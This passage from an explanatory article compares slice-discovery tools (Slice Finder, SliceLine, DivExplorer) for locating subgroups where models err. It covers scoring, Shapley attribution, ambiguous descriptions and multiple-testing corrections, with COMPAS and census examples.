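Pastor and colleagues found this weakness using an artificial table of 50,000 rows and ten yes-or-no columns. They built in errors that occurred only when three particular columns had the same value. With its usual settings, Slice Finder returned six slices that were too broad, each with two conditions. It found the correct three-condition slices only when the researchers raised the minimum to 1.65.

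They also tested what people conclude from such output. They trained a model to be wrong about defendants over 45 charged with misdemeanors, then asked 35 computer science students to identify the groups most affected by errors. Most students who had Slice Finder's results named only one of the two conditions, because the program had stopped at single conditions. Of the students who used the researchers' own tool, 89% named at least one condition. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about nine students.

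### SliceLine: trading size against error

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that skipping the subsets of reported slices might hide the ones with the largest errors. Their program gives every slice a score instead:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1)

Here n is the number of rows in the table, |S| is the number in the slice, and α is the weight on error. An extra condition usually makes a slice smaller, which lowers the score, so it has to raise the error rate enough to make up for that. At a weight of 0.95, which the researchers used in most of their tests, the two invented models get these scores:

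| Slice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People with brown hair | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Women with brown hair | 1.31 | 1.53 |

The correct description scores higher both times. But whether SliceLine returns any slices depends on the weight. It returns only slices with positive scores, and at a weight of 0.8 no slice of either test set has one. At 0.5, no slice of any table can score above zero, because a slice can't contain more errors than the whole table.

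SliceLine is also fast. It took 5.6 seconds to search combinations of up to three conditions on a version of the census table with 14 columns and 162 possible single conditions. Sagadeeva and Boehm report running times, scores and slice sizes but not slice descriptions, so their results don't show how often gender appeared.

### DivExplorer: how much does "female" add?

Pastor and colleagues' own tool, DivExplorer, calculates the error rate of every combination above a minimum size. It then estimates how much each condition contributes. The *divergence* Δ of a subgroup is its error rate minus the overall error rate. To divide this among the conditions, DivExplorer uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the conditions one at a time, in every possible order. A condition's contribution is the average change in divergence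 when it joins:

Δ(a | I) = Σ_J [|J|! (|I| − |J| − 1)! / |I|!] × [Δ(J with a) − Δ(J)]

I is the full set of conditions, a is the condition in question, and J runs over every subset of the other conditions, including the empty set.

With two conditions, this is the average of two differences. Under model A, the error rate is 1.2 points above average for women and 27 points above average for people with brown hair. Adding "woman" to "brown hair" does not change the error rate, so "woman" contributes (1.2 + 0) / 2, or 0.6 of the 27 points. Under model B, the two differences are 2.1 and 9 points, so "woman" contributes about 5.6 of the 27.9 points.

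The main example in *Looking for Trouble* is COMPAS, a system that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 8.8% as high-risk. Among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offenses, the rate was 30.8%. Prior offenses contributed most to the difference, followed by race, while "male" contributed little. Removing "male" from the group's description lowers the rate only to 29.9%.

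Sex matters more in this subgroup than its small contribution suggests. Men make up about 87% of the subgroup, so the overall rate is mostly the rate for men. The published figures imply a rate of very roughly 24% for women, against 31% for men. A condition that most of the group meets can have a small contribution even when the conditional gap is fairly large. The same thing happens with model B, where "woman" gets only a fifth of the credit although the error rate for brown-haired women is four times that for brown-haired men.

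DivExplorer can also shorten its list by removing a description if dropping one of its conditions changes the divergence by no more than a chosen limit. On the census data, a limit of 5 points reduced 4,534 descriptions to 40, and the top one changed from "married white professionals with no capital gains" to "married professionals". The tool's page on PyPI, a directory of Python software, shows an example with a limit of 1 point, which would remove the COMPAS description with "male".

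This is a sensible way to avoid over-narrow descriptions, but it can also hide a bias when most of the group is one sex. If 90% of brown-haired people were women, model B's error rate would be 40% for the women and 37% for everyone with brown hair. With a limit of 5 points, DivExplorer would remove "women with brown hair" because the two rates differ by only 3 points.

Pastor and colleagues also warn that Shapley values divide the credit between conditions that occur together. If two conditions always occur together, each gets half of what it would get alone. The census table has columns for sex, marital status and family relationship, and every husband is also male and married. "Married" and "husband" made the largest overall contributions to false alarms, and "male" came sixth, but part of the credit for "husband" might belong to "male".

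The numbers themselves appear to be solid. Wu, a reviewer who checked the code, reproduced the paper's results with the authors' help.

### Two descriptions of the same errors

Even a complete table may not determine which description is correct. Plumb and colleagues show this with a small example that has two yes-or-no features, X and Y. Let X be "female" and Y be "single", and suppose a test set has 250 people in each of the four combinations. The model is wrong about everyone who is female or single, so it is right only about married men. At least four descriptions fit:

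| Description | How a reviewer might read it |
|---|---|
| Women, and single men | Mainly a gender bias |
| Single people, and married women | Mainly a problem with marital status |
| Women, and single people | Two separate problems |
| Everyone except married men | A model that works for only one group |

All four descriptions cover the same 750 errors. More data of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them, because they would agree about every new person too. Changing someone's sex in the table and running the model again wouldn't help either. Being female and being single are each enough to cause an error, so the two features play the same role.

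Slice Finder would return "women" and "single people". The error rate is 100% in each of these slices and 50% among everyone else, which gives an effect size of 1.41. Single women are in both slices. The slices also tie on size and effect, so if the user asks for only one, whether the reviewer sees gender or marital status depends on how the program happens to break ties.

Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which splits the data into groups that don't overlap. A tree that splits on sex first would return "women" and "single men", while one that splits on marital status first would return "single people" and "married women". In their census results, the tree split on marriage first, so every later slice in its top five included the condition "not married", whether or not the failure was limited to unmarried people.

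The choice of wording also affects benchmarks. If the answer key lists "women" and "single men" and a method returns "single people" and "married women", its discovery rate is zero at strict thresholds, even though it found every error. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by requiring any two blindspots in a model to differ in the values of at least two features, as "single women" and "married men" do.

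A reviewer is better off reporting all four error rates, because each of the shorter descriptions obscures the fact that error rates differ by sex among married people but not among single people.

### False alarms from testing many subgroups

A program that tests many slices will find some that look bad only by chance. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m tests is

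1 − 0.95^m

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34% across 8 independent tests and over 99% across 100. Testing the 162 single conditions in the census table would produce about eight false alarms even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 162 tests, a slice would need a p-value below about 0.0003. This prevents most false alarms but misses many real failures. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. Both require knowing the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a search that stops once it has found enough slices.

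Slice Finder uses *α-investing* instead. The program starts with a budget of risk, spends some on each test and earns more whenever it finds a significant slice. This limits the ratio

expected number of false discoveries / expected number of all discoveries

to a level the user chooses. In a test on the census data, α-investing was slightly more accurate than the other two methods. Chung and colleagues had the program bet its whole budget on each test, since it tests the largest slices first and these are the most likely to be real failures. This may leave little to spend on narrow slices such as "women with brown hair", which come later. The slices in the census table above did not go through this check. For that part of the study, the researchers simply assumed that every slice was significant, including the one with only 67 people.

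*AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a search that also requires a low p-value and a minimum size, and uses p-values to decide which slices to extend first. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely with SliceLine because users look at only a few slices, which are typically large, but this holds only for big gaps in error rate. SliceLine's default minimum slice size for their census table is about 326 people. If the overall error rate is 13%, the worst of 10,000 independent groups of that size would look about 7 percentage points worse than average by chance.

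*Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) surveys 12 methods and lists statistical significance as a condition only for Slice Finder. In an illustrative example, a loan model is right about all seven women but only six of nine men, and the paper suggests that experts may want to look into the results for men. But if three errors fell at random on 16 people, all three would fall on men 15% of the time. Measuring the gap again on new people would guard against mistaking a chance difference for a real one.

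These corrections are designed to prevent reports of failures that don't exist, but they can't be used to determine whether "women" belongs in a description. Under model A, the error rate is 40% for brown-haired women and 11% for everyone else, a difference that would survive any correction.

### Why this doesn't carry over to photos

All these programs need columns, and unlabeled photos have none. Godfrey and colleagues point out that someone has to discover the images' attributes before slicing can begin. Plumb and colleagues add that nobody can realistically list every meaningful group of images to check each one.

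Without columns, a program can't rank descriptions with fewer conditions higher, because it has no conditions to count. In a cluster of photos of brown-haired women, "brown hair" and "woman" aren't separate conditions, so the program can't drop "woman" and test "brown hair" alone. It also can't look up the brown-haired men outside the cluster.

Even in a table, the number of conditions depends on how somebody designed the columns. "Husband" counts as one condition in the census data but implies both a sex and a marital status, so Slice Finder listed husbands and wives separately even though "married" was at the top of the list. Words that describe photos have the same problem, since "brunette" is a single word but most readers will picture a woman.

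CelebA is an exception because its photos come with labels, so researchers could run any of these searches on models like the ones in the Domino example. For other collections, a program could tag the photos to build a table, but any wrong tags would carry over into the search, which would also miss any attribute the program didn't tag.
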